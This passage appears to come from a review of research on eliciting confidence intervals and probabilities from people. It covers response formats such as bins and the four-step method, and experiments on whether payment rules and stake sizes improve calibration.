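Researchers can also let people choose a range first and then ask how confident they are in it. In the *four-step method*, an expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then estimates the chance that the range contains the truth. In an abstract quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) report that 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which they call a substantial improvement on previous studies.

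Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found a more striking difference in two experiments. People were severely overconfident when they produced intervals for a given probability, but their overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged the probability that the same intervals contained the truth. The small-sample model would predict this result. It also fits the informativeness account, because people don't have to choose between a precise range and a correct one when judging an interval.

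| How people gave the interval | Hit rate for 80% intervals |
|---|---|
| One range (Soll and Klayman) | 39% |
| Two separate bounds (Soll and Klayman) | 57% |
| Range first, then confidence: experts (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues) | 68% |
| Range first, then confidence: online participants (Mandel and colleagues) | 62% to 67% |

Only the top two rows can be compared directly. The others come from different people answering different questions, so easier questions could explain part of their advantage.

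### Best guess first or last

The four-step method asks for the bounds before the best guess. Its supporters worry that people who start with a best guess will stay too close to it and give a narrow range. They also hope that thinking about extreme values will improve the guess.

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned participants to give their best guess either first or last. The order had no significant effect on width, confidence or hit rate in any of the three experiments. In the first, ranges averaged 42.0 points wide when the guess came first and 42.7 when it came last. Soll and Klayman had also found no difference in hit rates. But Block and Harper found that writing down a best guess first made people less overprecise, the opposite of what supporters of the four-step method would expect.

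Asking for the bounds first may improve the guess a little. Errors averaged about 21 points across the three experiments and were 1.5 to 2 points smaller when the bounds came first, but only one of nine separate tests was significant. Mandel and colleagues doubt that this justifies three extra questions if the researcher only wants a best guess. If the survey needs the bounds anyway, putting them first adds no questions.

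### Spreading probability over bins

In a more elaborate format, the researcher divides the whole scale into bins, such as 0–10% and 11–20%, and people assign a probability to each one. The researcher can then calculate an interval for any confidence level. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, found that 90% intervals calculated from bins were wider than intervals people stated directly, and more likely to contain the truth. They reported that the advantage did not depend on the width of the scale or of the bins. People who had used bins also considered a wider range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals.

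Hu and Simmons expected to confirm that bins reduce overconfidence, but they suspected that the earlier comparison was unfair. Someone who sees ten empty bins may feel obliged to put a little probability in most of them, including some they consider impossible. The interval calculated from the bins would then be wider even though the person was no less confident. So they measured confidence with the same questions in every group, whether or not people had filled in bins.

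In one of the ten preregistered studies, 1,816 people predicted the percentage of respondents with a given preference, such as Thanksgiving over Christmas. They then judged how likely their prediction was to be within 5 points of the truth. People who had first filled in bins gave probabilities 3.4 points higher than those who had stated a 90% interval, and more than 4 points higher than those who had done neither, but their predictions were no more accurate. Across the ten studies, bins usually raised confidence slightly and never significantly lowered it.

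The implied 90% intervals were still wider in most of the studies that compared them. Hu and Simmons explain that people tend to put most of the probability near their best guess, which reassures them, and scatter the rest over distant bins. Two of the basketball studies provide some evidence that people don't sincerely believe the answer could be in those distant bins. One group first marked every bin that might contain the answer and then assigned probabilities, and over 60% of this group gave some probability to bins they had not marked.

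Hu and Simmons also failed to replicate the carry-over from bins to later intervals, which counts against the idea that bins teach people to consider more possibilities. But if people were simply putting something in every bin, the layout of the bins should matter, and Haran and colleagues found the same result across different layouts.

Bins may still be useful for telling better-informed people from worse-informed ones. Rothschild (2012), in *Expectations*, asked 249 people about quantities such as petrol prices, calories and the unemployment rate. About half gave separate upper and lower bounds, and the rest distributed 100 points over bins centred on their own best guess. Both groups' answers were slightly too narrow. In the bins group, people with narrower distributions tended to be more accurate, but this relationship was weaker or absent in the group that gave bounds.

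In Rothschild's data, guesses of the unemployment rate varied between people by about 3.9% of their average, while a typical person's own distribution implied an uncertainty of only 1.3%. Most people must therefore have considered other participants' guesses very unlikely. The reverse was true of petrol prices, where guesses varied by 1.5% and the typical uncertainty was 2.6%, perhaps because people see those prices every day.

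## Experiments that pay for intervals: do hit rates and widths improve?

If people give narrow ranges mainly because such ranges are useful in conversation, they should give wider ones when they are paid more for honest 90% intervals. Krawczyk (2011), in *Overconfident for real?*, ran one of the few direct tests. One group earned money under a version of the interval score, and a control group did not. The paid group gave wider intervals that contained the true value more often. Krawczyk also tried feedback and an explicit warning, but payment had a stronger effect than either.

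### Effort, habit or caution

Krawczyk concludes that people give narrow intervals partly because they make too little mental effort, and that payment can encourage them to make more. But the same result would appear if people knew how uncertain they were all along and payment gave them a reason to say so. Risk aversion could also produce it, because the interval score leads risk-averse people to widen their intervals.

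A predictor whose errors have a standard deviation of 8, but who believes it is 4, will honestly give a 90% interval that is 13.2 points wide and contains the truth 59% of the time. If they are as risk-averse as the person in the discussion of the interval score, they do best by widening the interval by about 10%. This raises their hit rate to about 64%, although they have learned nothing about the group or the size of their own errors.

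The midpoints of the intervals can help separate these explanations. Midpoints should move closer to the truth if people put the extra effort into remembering relevant facts. If they instead imagine ways they could be wrong, only the bounds will move, which will look just like caution.

An experiment on probabilities gives less support to the effort explanation. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, studied 190 amateur bridge players in Warsaw. After the bidding in each deal, players wrote down the chance that the winner of the bidding would take the promised number of tricks. In two tournaments, three players picked at random received 100 zloty each (about €23) whatever they had forecast. In two others, the three received up to 200 zloty, depending on their accuracy.

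The 2,318 forecasts were poorly calibrated, and paying for accuracy made no difference. Players made about 40% of the contracts that forecasters considered impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of those considered certain or almost certain.

However, the payment gave forecasters little incentive to improve. Each paid tournament had just under 40 forecasters, so raising one's average score over about a dozen forecasts by 5% of the score's range increased one's expected earnings by less than one zloty. The results per player are also compatible with payment reducing the average error by as much as 4 percentage points. Since everyone in a tournament had the same kind of payment, differences between the hands dealt in the four tournaments could have hidden an effect of payment.

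Krawczyk and Wilamowski add that the players may have been motivated to judge the contracts well even without payment. Most people have no such motivation when estimating the weight of a Boeing 787, so payment could improve their answers more.

### Money or a different question?

Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2003), in *Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence*, reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%, but they combined money with a different question. They asked people how many of their intervals contained the right answer, and compared the actual number of hits with that estimate instead of the usual benchmark, the requested confidence level. The bonus, described earlier, rewarded people for judging their own hits accurately, not for giving honest intervals.

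The 65% is therefore the joint effect of two changes. Another experiment gives an idea of how much effect the question alone can have. Dargnies and Hollard (2009), in *Incentives to learn calibration*, asked 87 people, mostly students, at the Sorbonne in Paris for 10%, 50% and 90% intervals on ten questions about general knowledge and economics. Participants then estimated their own hits and earned money for accurate estimates, as in the experiment by Cesarini and colleagues. Before this task, 53 of the 87 had a training session, and the other 34 were the control group.

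| Confidence requested | Hits out of ten if calibrated | Control group's own estimate | Control group's actual hits | Trained group's actual hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.47 | 2.03 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 5 | 5.56 | 3.32 | 3.80 |
| 90% | 9 | 8.04 | 4.81 | 5.33 |

By the usual method, the control group's 90% intervals fell short by 4.19 hits. Measured against people's own estimates of their number of hits, the same intervals fell short by 3.23, or 23% less. If these people had estimated six hits, like the participants in the experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern describe, the shortfall would have been 72% smaller than by the usual method. The change of question could therefore account for between about a third and all of the reduction that Cesarini and colleagues found.

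The change doesn't always make people look better. At the 50% level, the control group's shortfall grows from 1.68 hits to 2.24. At the 10% level, the change turns underconfidence into overconfidence, because people had twice as many hits as a calibrated person would but fewer than they thought they had.

Cesarini and colleagues conclude that much of the overconfidence is an artefact of the response format, and that people have "a deep aversion to setting broad confidence intervals". They attribute this aversion to the trade-off between informativeness and accuracy. Krawczyk's result is equally consistent with this explanation and with a lack of effort, since a penalty for misses gives people a reason to overcome their reluctance to give wide intervals.

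### Thirty minutes of practice with money and feedback

The trained group's session lasted about thirty minutes and gave them several reasons to improve. They answered each of twenty questions by choosing an interval inside a reference interval that was certain to contain the answer. €1 was at stake on each question under the most likely interval rule with c at 1/2, although the instructions described the payments as losses.

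After each question, participants saw everyone's intervals, ranked from narrowest to widest, with the payment for each. They also saw a ranking of everyone's scores. In the later test, participants got no such feedback and learned how they would be paid only after stating their intervals.

The training had little effect. With 90% intervals, the trained group averaged 5.33 hits and the control group averaged 4.81. Dargnies and Hollard found no significant difference between the groups at any of the three confidence levels. The trained group's median 90% interval was wider on six of the ten questions and narrower on one, so people may have become slightly more cautious. They also became more cautious with their 10% intervals, which were already too wide.

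Dargnies and Hollard emphasise a different result, that the training improved men's calibration but not women's. The evidence for this is thin. The median number of hits for men's 90% intervals was one higher with training, but the comparison involves about 14 untrained and 22 trained men and is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.089). In their regression, the difference between men and women in the effect of training is far from significant (p = 0.38 for 90% intervals).

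They also report that training raised the chance of a hit on almost every question. But the regression measures the effect of training on each question relative to its effect on the first, where the trained group seems to have done worse. After adjusting for this, most of the gains are small, and the trained group still did worse on two of the other nine questions.

The effect may have been weak partly because the training didn't reward 90% intervals. Participants kept an average of €8.42 out of €20, or 42%. A calibrated, risk-neutral person whose belief has a standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 would state intervals with about 70% coverage and expect to keep 41%. Someone with that much uncertainty who mastered the training task would have learned to state 70% intervals, and would then have had to widen them by more than half for the test.

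The feedback may have made this worse. The highest payment on each question went to the narrowest correct interval, and some of these intervals must have been correct by luck. People who copied the most successful players would have learned to take more risk.

Dargnies and Hollard also compare their results with an earlier experiment by Biais and colleagues, in which participants without incentives averaged only 3.6 hits with their 90% intervals. They suggest that payment explains the difference, but only half of their questions came from that experiment. They also replaced the hardest questions after a pilot (Dargnies and Hollard, 2008, a longer version of the same paper), which would raise hit rates even without payment.

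### Wide intervals for an unfamiliar process

Peeters and Wolk paid participants for the intervals themselves and didn't ask for a confidence level. In their experiment, 72 students watched a line on a screen that started at zero and moved up or down at random with each step. The line stopped when it reached an upper or lower limit, or after 100 steps. In each of twenty rounds, the students placed two markers on a scale from 0 to 100 to predict when the next line would reach a limit.

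The maximum bonus for a round was €6. Bonuses followed the most likely interval rule with g set to 2, so a correct interval covering 30% of the scale earned 49% of the maximum. The screen showed the possible payment as people moved the markers. They were paid for eight random draws from the twenty rounds and earned €16.59 on average, including a €3 fee.

Half of the students saw a calm process, in which about a third of the lines reached a limit in time, and the other half saw a volatile one, in which about two thirds did. The table compares the average interval in each condition with the best interval for a risk-neutral person who knows the process. The coverage figures follow from the process and count only lines that reach a limit in time.

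| Condition | Best interval | Its coverage | Average interval stated | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 51 to 83 | about 47% | 42.8 to 80.0 | about 53% |
| Volatile | 21 to 51 | about 44% | 32.3 to 75.8 | about 54% |

Peeters and Wolk report average interval widths of 38.2 in the calm condition and 44.5 in the volatile one, apparently counting both end points. Counted the same way, the best widths are 33 and 31, so people's intervals were about 16% and 44% too wide.

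People in the calm condition improved with practice, and their intervals were about 3 points narrower in the last ten rounds than in the first ten. In the volatile condition, intervals widened by about 2.7 points, further from the best width, although people got better at choosing where to place an interval of the width they used.

Most round-to-round adjustments were sensible. People narrowed their intervals after a hit, and moved them down if the line had stopped earlier than they expected. But in the volatile condition, people also moved their intervals down after a line had failed to reach a limit, at least in the first ten rounds. Peeters and Wolk think this was the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a late result makes an early one more likely next time.

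The two best intervals meet only at 51, but participants' average stated intervals overlap from 43 to 76. Participants therefore gave fairly similar answers for very different processes, and those in the volatile condition centred their intervals near the middle of the scale. Perhaps they moved the markers too little from a starting point there, or were slow to learn that most successful lines finished early.

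It's hard to know how much of this was the participants' fault, because everyone in a condition watched the same lines in the same order. If that sequence contained unusually late finishes, it would have misled all 36 people in the same direction, and recruiting more participants wouldn't have helped. Repeating the experiment with a new sequence for each person would show whether volatility itself was the problem.

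The incentive to find the best width also differed between conditions. In the calm condition, an interval with the average bounds is expected to earn 96% of the maximum. The remaining 4% is worth less than 2 cents per paid round, because most lines never reached a limit. In the volatile condition, the average bounds are expected to earn only about 80%, so participants had more to gain from narrower and earlier intervals, but they didn't find them.

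### Do widths respond to predictability?

Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013) looked at how the same people's interval widths changed. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, players guessed which number from 110 to 170 another player had chosen. Each player earned the lower of the two players' numbers minus 85% of their own, so it was best to match the other player. They played twice, without learning the result of the first round. For 34 of the 64 participants, the second round added a penalty for choosing less than 170, which made high numbers more attractive. The rules stayed the same for the other 30.

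In the first round, the intervals averaged about 18 points wide. Schlag and van der Weele report that in the second round, the average width barely changed for the group without the penalty but fell by 26% for the group with it. Choices were also more predictable with the penalty, with a standard deviation of 17.5 compared with 19.4 without it. The average interval moved up with the penalty, and in both groups it contained the most common choice.

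This is good evidence that people narrow their intervals when they feel more certain, but the size of the reduction is hard to interpret. The spread of actual choices was only 10% smaller, and under this bonus the best width usually changes less than the spread does. But the players had seen no results, so they had to guess how strongly others would react to the penalty and may have expected more agreement than there was. The group with the penalty also started with slightly wider intervals, so a little of the drop may be regression to the mean.

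It is unclear whether 18 points was the right width to begin with. Someone who thinks all numbers from 110 to 170 are equally likely should state an interval of 30 points. If a third of the players chose one end of the scale and the rest were spread evenly, the best interval would be only 15 points wide. The standard deviation would then be 20, close to the actual figure. So 18 points could be much too narrow or slightly too wide, depending on the shape of the distribution.

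Players predicted one person's choice rather than a group's average. The result suggests that interval widths for group averages would also vary with uncertainty, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Several guesses instead of a range

Eyting and Schmidt (2020), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, avoided mentioning confidence levels in a different way. They asked for several single-number predictions of the same quantity, each with its own penalties for guessing too high or too low. With penalties of 19 to 1, the same ratio as in the interval score, the best prediction is one end of a 90% interval, and reversing the penalties gives the other end.

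People make such adjustments in ordinary life. Someone who expects a project to take ten days might promise it in twelve if finishing late would be expensive. Eyting and Schmidt argue that this is more natural than stating probabilities, which most people rarely do.

A laboratory experiment on five quantities compared these point predictions with spreading probability over bins. The penalties determined each participant's chance of winning a prize, and a proper scoring rule for probabilities determined that chance for participants who used bins. The point predictions took less time, and participants found them less difficult. The predictions also agreed better with a decision participants made afterwards. They were more accurate when participants had received different information and so held different beliefs, but neither method was better on every measure.

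The bins seem to have influenced people's answers. New information improved the point predictions more than the bin answers, as if people who used bins stayed too close to the layout they were shown. In a separate experiment, Eyting and Schmidt changed the position and width of the bins, and both the centre and the spread of the reported beliefs changed considerably. Haran, Moore and Morewedge had found that the advantage of bins over stated intervals didn't depend on the layout. Both findings can be right, because the intervals from bins could vary with the layout and still always be wider than those from a direct question.

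Another advantage of point predictions for group averages is that the researcher doesn't need to know in advance where the answers will lie. With bins 10 points wide, someone who is sure the average is between 51 and 59 puts everything in one bin, and so does someone who is sure it is 55, so the researcher can't tell them apart. Both groups in this comparison earned money for accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method needs payment to work.

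### Too narrow or too wide compared with what?

Unpaid 90% intervals are too narrow and the intervals that Peeters and Wolk paid for were too wide, but the two have similar hit rates. Unpaid 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time. An interval with the average bounds in Peeters and Wolk's experiment would contain it 53% or 54% of the time. The real hit rate was probably somewhat lower, because individual intervals were more scattered than their average.

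The difference comes mostly from the benchmark. Researchers compare the hit rate of unpaid intervals with the 90% they asked for. Peeters and Wolk compared their participants' intervals with the interval that earns the most on average, which contained the finishing time in less than half of cases because the bonus penalised width heavily and the process was hard to predict. By the 90% standard, their participants would look badly overprecise.

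The benchmark also assumes that people know the process. The students had seen only two examples before their first prediction, but their inexperience explains the early rounds better than the late ones, especially in the volatile condition, where intervals kept growing.

The tasks also differ. A trivia question asks people to remember or guess a single fact, without showing them that they could be wrong. Peeters and Wolk's participants watched a visibly random line and missed repeatedly. They also chose their bounds on a scale that showed every possible answer, which may have encouraged wider ranges.

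The rule probably explains some of the width, because a miss paid nothing and, at least in the calm condition, widening the range reduced the payment only a little. But people don't always exploit a payment that favours wide ranges. Schlag and van der Weele note that Budescu and Du paid participants in proportion to their accuracy, which favours extremely wide ranges. Yet those participants gave the overly narrow 90% intervals described earlier. Eyting and Schmidt describe the incentives in that experiment as "unspecific", so participants may not have realised how easily they could earn more by giving wider ranges.

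Krawczyk's result compares paid with unpaid answers, so it doesn't depend on any of these benchmarks. That makes it the best evidence here that payment widens intervals, but it concerns a rule for a requested confidence level, so it doesn't show what a bonus for narrow ranges would do.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compared a flat fee, the interval score and a bonus for narrow correct intervals on the same question about a group's average. Schlag and van der Weele suggested in 2015 that their rule might be a good alternative to the one Krawczyk used, but said nobody had tested this yet.

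Such an experiment could easily miss the difference between the two rules. If the researcher asks for 90% intervals under the interval score and sets c at 1/2 for the most likely interval rule, the predictor in the running example should give almost the same answer under both. The answers diverge only for people who are much more or much less certain than this predictor. The table shows this for calibrated, risk-neutral people with bell-shaped beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100.

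| Standard deviation of the belief | Width, interval score at 90% | Hit rate | Width, most likely interval rule | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 90% | 9.6 | 98% |
| 8 | 26.3 | 90% | 26.7 | 90% |
| 20 | 65.8 | 90% | 41.0 | 70% |

The questions should therefore range from averages that people know well to ones they can hardly guess. If participants follow the incentives, their ranges will widen sharply with uncertainty under the interval score and much more gently under the other rule. If the ranges widen equally under both, participants are probably giving their usual range and ignoring the formula.

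People paid by the interval score are asked for a 90% range, while those paid by the most likely interval rule are asked simply for a range. A single unpaid group would therefore differ from one of the paid groups in the question as well as the payment. The 65% reduction that Cesarini and colleagues found has this problem. Two unpaid groups, one for each wording, would avoid it. Their flat fees should equal the average earnings of the matching paid group, so that nobody tries harder just because they earn more overall.

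Participants in every group should also estimate the chance that each of their intervals contains the average. They should receive a flat fee for this, since paying for the estimate's accuracy could change the intervals. The researcher could then see whether paying for intervals brings people's confidence closer to their hit rate or only widens the intervals.

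## Experiments on the reward itself: when its size or explanation distorts the report

Researchers can test whether a payment rule produces honest answers by telling people the right answer and then paying them to report it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) did this with probabilities in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, and found that people reported the truth less often when they could see exactly how the payment worked.

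### Paying people to repeat a number

Students in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen and read the chance that the computer would pick the red one. They then stated the chance that it had picked red, so the right answer was the number they had just read. They did this ten times, with chances of 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%.

Everyone could win $8 under the lottery-ticket rule described earlier and read that an accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning. The five groups had about 60 people each and differed only in what else they learned about the rule. The table shows how often people stated a chance other than the one they had been given.

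| What people learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | When the chance was 50% | When it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |
| A description in words, without numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| The chance of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| The chance they had earned, after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
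| The same group: last two rounds | 34.1% | 25.5% | 40.5% |

Most of these false reports were not misclicks. In the group that saw every chance of winning, they were off by 17 percentage points on average. Only 15% of this group answered correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who knew only that accuracy paid best.

Every group answered the same question, so confusion about it can't explain the difference. The calculator, which combined the chances for the two urns into one overall chance of winning, helped somewhat. Danz and colleagues estimate that difficulty combining the chances accounts for about a quarter of the false reports in the fully informed group when the chance was not 50%. They attribute 38% to the task itself and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the payment.

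### Cheap mistakes and a safer-looking answer

Suppose the chance that the urn is red is 80%. The honest answer, 80%, gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Answering 70% gives a 91% chance if the urn is red and 51% if it is blue, or 83% overall. The lower answer therefore reduces the overall chance by one percentage point but raises the chance if the urn is blue by 15 points. Answering 50% guarantees a 75% chance whichever urn the computer picked.

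A false report lowers the overall chance of winning the prize by the square of its distance from the truth. Missing by 10 points lowers it by 1 percentage point, and missing by 30 lowers it by 9. One percentage point of the chance to win $8 is worth 8 cents, and each answer had only a 1 in 15 chance of counting for payment, so a 10-point misreport cost about half a cent on average.

The low cost of misreporting explains why people could do it, but not why they chose the middle of the scale. In the fully informed group, 54% of the false reports for chances other than 50% moved towards 50% without passing it, while 33% moved towards the nearer end of the scale. This difference was just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.058). One participant stayed at 50% "because you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways". The group without numbers showed no such tendency towards the middle.

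In theory, risk aversion shouldn't matter under this rule, and the participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict their false reports. But someone can dislike facing a 36% chance in the bad case even if the overall chance is higher. Danz and colleagues tested this by offering 162 people a choice of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, with the same chances of winning but no question about beliefs. Fewer than half chose the pair with the best overall chance. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 51% chose a pair more evenly balanced than the best one, and 20% chose a less balanced one. No one told these participants which pair was best, so some may have miscalculated.

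In the group that got feedback after each round, false reports became more common as people learned about the payment. Danz and colleagues treat this as further evidence of a bias towards the centre. Yet in the last two rounds, 27.5% of this group's answers for chances other than 50% had moved towards the nearer end of the scale and only 8.7% towards the centre. This may be because the feedback showed only the chance of winning for the urn the computer had picked. That was usually the likelier urn, and for that urn a more extreme answer always gives a higher chance of winning.

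Participants only had to repeat a number for their first answer, but a similar bias appeared when they updated their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. When the draws left real uncertainty, 11.6% of the fully informed group's estimates were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the group without numbers.

### How the centre bias can change a study's conclusion

To see whether this matters in practice, Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Students added numbers for money, chose between a fixed rate and a tournament, and estimated their chance of ranking first out of four. Among those who knew only that accuracy paid best, men's estimates were about 15 percentage points higher than those of women who performed similarly. Among those who saw the chances of winning the prize, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

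The conclusion about competition changed too. Without the numbers, confidence explained part of men's greater willingness to enter the tournament, and adjusting for it reduced the gender gap from 26 to 15 points. With the numbers, adjusting for confidence didn't reduce the gap at all.

These results are weaker evidence than the urn experiment. The two groups had only 74 and 68 students, and the 11-point difference between their confidence gaps has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance. However, the difference is in the direction that a pull towards the centre would produce, and the group without the numbers matched the original study.

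### The prospect of winning raises confidence

Money can also change how sure people feel. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018) showed participants two striped patches for 0.15 seconds and asked which had the stronger contrast. Participants learned only after choosing whether they could win €1, could lose €1, or had nothing at stake. They then stated the probability that their choice was correct.

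The payment worked much like the random-chance method that Pęski and Stewart recommend for close guesses, so people had the best chance of winning or keeping the euro if they reported their probability honestly. The stake couldn't affect their choice, because they learned about it after they had chosen.

In the first experiment, with 24 participants, people's confidence better distinguished correct choices from incorrect ones when money was at stake, whether they stood to win or lose it. But the prospect of winning €1 also raised their average confidence by about 2 percentage points, and the prospect of losing €1 lowered it by about the same amount. Because people were overconfident to begin with, possible losses improved their calibration and possible gains worsened it.

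Lebreton and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because people treat the good or bad feeling that comes with the stake as information about how well they have done. Greater care can't explain the pattern, because it should have made people less overconfident in both cases. Wishful thinking doesn't fit either, because people also want to avoid losses, so it should have raised confidence in both.

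The same shift appeared in a second experiment that paid participants only for correct choices, not for accurate confidence, so they are unlikely to have shifted because they misunderstood the payment rule. The good effect disappeared in that version, which makes sense if people examine their confidence more carefully only when they are paid for its accuracy. The good effect may also be less reliable than the shift, since Hoven and colleagues later used the same task and did not find it.

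Incentives may bias people less when they predict a group's average, because they are judging a fact about the world. Across four experiments, *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* found that incentives biased people's confidence in their own decisions substantially more than their beliefs about outside events. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024) report a similar difference in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*. The group's average is an outside fact, but the person chooses the bounds of the range, so asking "How sure are you that your range is right?" may bring the bias back.

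### Paying people to predict their own memory

In *Reducing cheap talk?*, Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025) found a larger rise in confidence in two experiments with 128 and 129 people. After studying each of 60 words, participants gave the probability that they would remember it in a test a few minutes later. Everyone earned money for the words they remembered. Half could also gain or lose up to 5 cents per word depending on the accuracy of their prediction.

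| | Average prediction, unpaid | Average prediction, paid | Overconfidence, unpaid | Overconfidence, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 38% | 50% | 0.5 points | 14 points |
| Second experiment | 44% | 53% | 1 point | 9 points |

Paying people for accurate predictions had no significant effect on how many words they remembered. In the first experiment, it made them somewhat better at telling which words they would remember, but in the second, this improvement was small and not significant.

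The payment rule was not proper. The payment for a correct prediction rose in a straight line from zero at 50% to 5 cents at 0% or 100%, and an incorrect prediction lost the same amount. Anyone who thought they had less than a 50% chance of remembering a word should therefore have answered 0%, and anyone who thought their chance was above 50% should have answered 100%. Bröder and colleagues chose this rule because proper rules are harder to explain, and they acknowledge that it encourages extreme answers.

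That flaw doesn't easily explain the overconfidence. The unpaid group's average prediction in the first experiment was 38%, so for many words the rule should have pushed people's answers down to 0%. Someone who remembered 36% of the words would have earned 84 cents by predicting 0% for every word, while anyone who predicted 50% every time would have earned nothing. People's predictions rose even though this probably cost them money.

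People predicting their own memory can also adjust what they remember to fit their predictions, a problem that barely arises with large groups. A participant could learn only six words, then predict 100% for those and 0% for the rest. Bröder and colleagues prevented this by paying more for each additional word remembered than anyone could gain from a single prediction. They suspect that some earlier studies found better calibration because people had adjusted their performance to match their predictions.

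### A month's income for a correct answer

The stakes in these experiments may have been too small for people to take them seriously. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Sessions were randomly assigned a maximum bonus of 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130). The larger bonus was more than the median participant earned in a month.

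The students worked on tasks that reveal four common errors:

- ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test
- anchoring, or letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate
- turning over the wrong cards to check whether a rule is true
- giving the obvious but wrong answer to a trick question, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball

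With the larger bonus, people took about 40% longer to answer but hardly did any better. Only their answers to the trick questions improved significantly. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the tasks. A group of 68 experimental economists and students with training in the field had expected the larger bonus to improve performance by 25% on average.

Every student also answered some questions without a bonus, and their results were much the same. This comparison is less reliable because the unpaid questions always came first.

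Anchoring is the most relevant of the four errors for someone predicting a group's average. Students first considered whether a quantity, such as the population of Uzbekistan in millions, was above or below a number close to 20 or 80. They then estimated the quantity on a scale from 0 to 100 and could earn the bonus by coming within 2 of the right answer. A bonus worth a month's income didn't stop the arbitrary number from influencing their estimates, so a dollar is unlikely to stop the bounds of a scale from influencing a prediction.

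People were also about as confident with very large stakes as with small ones, which seems to contradict the experiments on confidence. But Enke and colleagues asked about confidence at the end and didn't pay for those answers, whereas Lebreton and colleagues asked while people were looking at the stake.

The Nairobi results don't show whether a bigger prize would remove the bias towards the centre, because an all-or-nothing bonus for a close guess doesn't let people choose a safer answer, as they could in the urn experiment. Raising the urn experiment's prize from $8 to $800 would increase the cost of a 10-point misreport from 8 cents to $8 when that answer counted. This might deter people who hadn't thought an 8-cent loss worth avoiding, but it wouldn't necessarily persuade those who want a decent chance of winning whichever urn the computer picks.

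### Paying everyone or almost nobody

Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, varied the chance of being paid in a study with over 3,800 participants. In the largest experiment, with 2,575 people, each participant had a card worth $1 or $3 and named a price for selling it back. The computer drew a random offer and bought the card for that amount if it was at least the named price. The best price is what the card is worth, because a higher one loses profitable sales and a lower one risks selling at a loss.

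Some participants were certain to receive their earnings. Others had a 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance of receiving them, and for another group the money was hypothetical. The chance of payment made no significant difference. In every group, people's prices were off by about half the card's value on average, and only 15.5% of all prices were exactly right.

The range of possible offers mattered more. For a $1 card, raising the highest possible offer from $4 to $5 or $6 increased the average error by 17 to 39 cents. This would happen if people's prices drifted towards the middle of the range, but people who picked prices at random would produce a similar pattern.

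People's errors were smaller, as a share of the card's value, when the card was worth $3. Drichoutis and colleagues interpret this as a response to the larger reward, but arithmetic may explain some of it. A 50-cent error is half the value of a $1 card but a sixth of the value of a $3 card. People also had less room to ask too much for the $3 card.

In another experiment, people sold their cards in an auction against other participants instead of to a computer. They came within 10% of the card's value 43% of the time, compared with 31% in the first experiment. Again, it made no difference whether the money was real. The form of the task seems to have affected people's answers more than the payment did.

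This suggests that paying a small random share of survey respondents may work about as well as paying all of them. The evidence is indirect, because these participants knew what their cards were worth and didn't have to predict anything.

### Should researchers pay at all?

A review by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) found that unpaid answers about beliefs were roughly as good as answers under complex payment rules. Danz and colleagues read the earlier literature differently, citing studies in which proper scoring rules did better than improper ones and paid answers did better than unpaid ones. Those studies judged answers by measures such as how close they came to the actual outcome or how well they matched people's own later decisions.

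Broader research on incentives helps explain the disagreement. Bröder and colleagues summarise several reviews. In one, Hertwig and Ortmann examined ten studies that compared paid with unpaid groups and found that when payment made a difference, it usually improved performance. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) looked at 74 studies and concluded that money helps when it makes people try harder and trying harder helps with the task. Bonner and colleagues (2000) reviewed 131 experiments and found that payment helped less often with judgements and choices than with memory or clerical tasks.

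By that standard, payment should help most when respondents could work out a better answer but don't make the effort. For example, people asked for the average number of hours their neighbours sleep can think about people they know. If they're asked for the average score on an unfamiliar psychological scale, they may have nothing useful to think about, and a bonus would only make them spend longer on a guess.

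These reviews provide better evidence about careless answers than about deliberately false ones, because people have no reason to make themselves look good or defend their political party in a laboratory task about coloured urns.

### Paying people without explaining the payment

The urn experiment suggests a practical compromise, which is to use a proper rule, tell people truthfully that an honest answer gives them the best chance of the bonus, and leave out the numbers. Danz and colleagues acknowledge that this produced the most accurate reports. They offered the 60 participants in that group the full details after the experiment, and only one asked for them.

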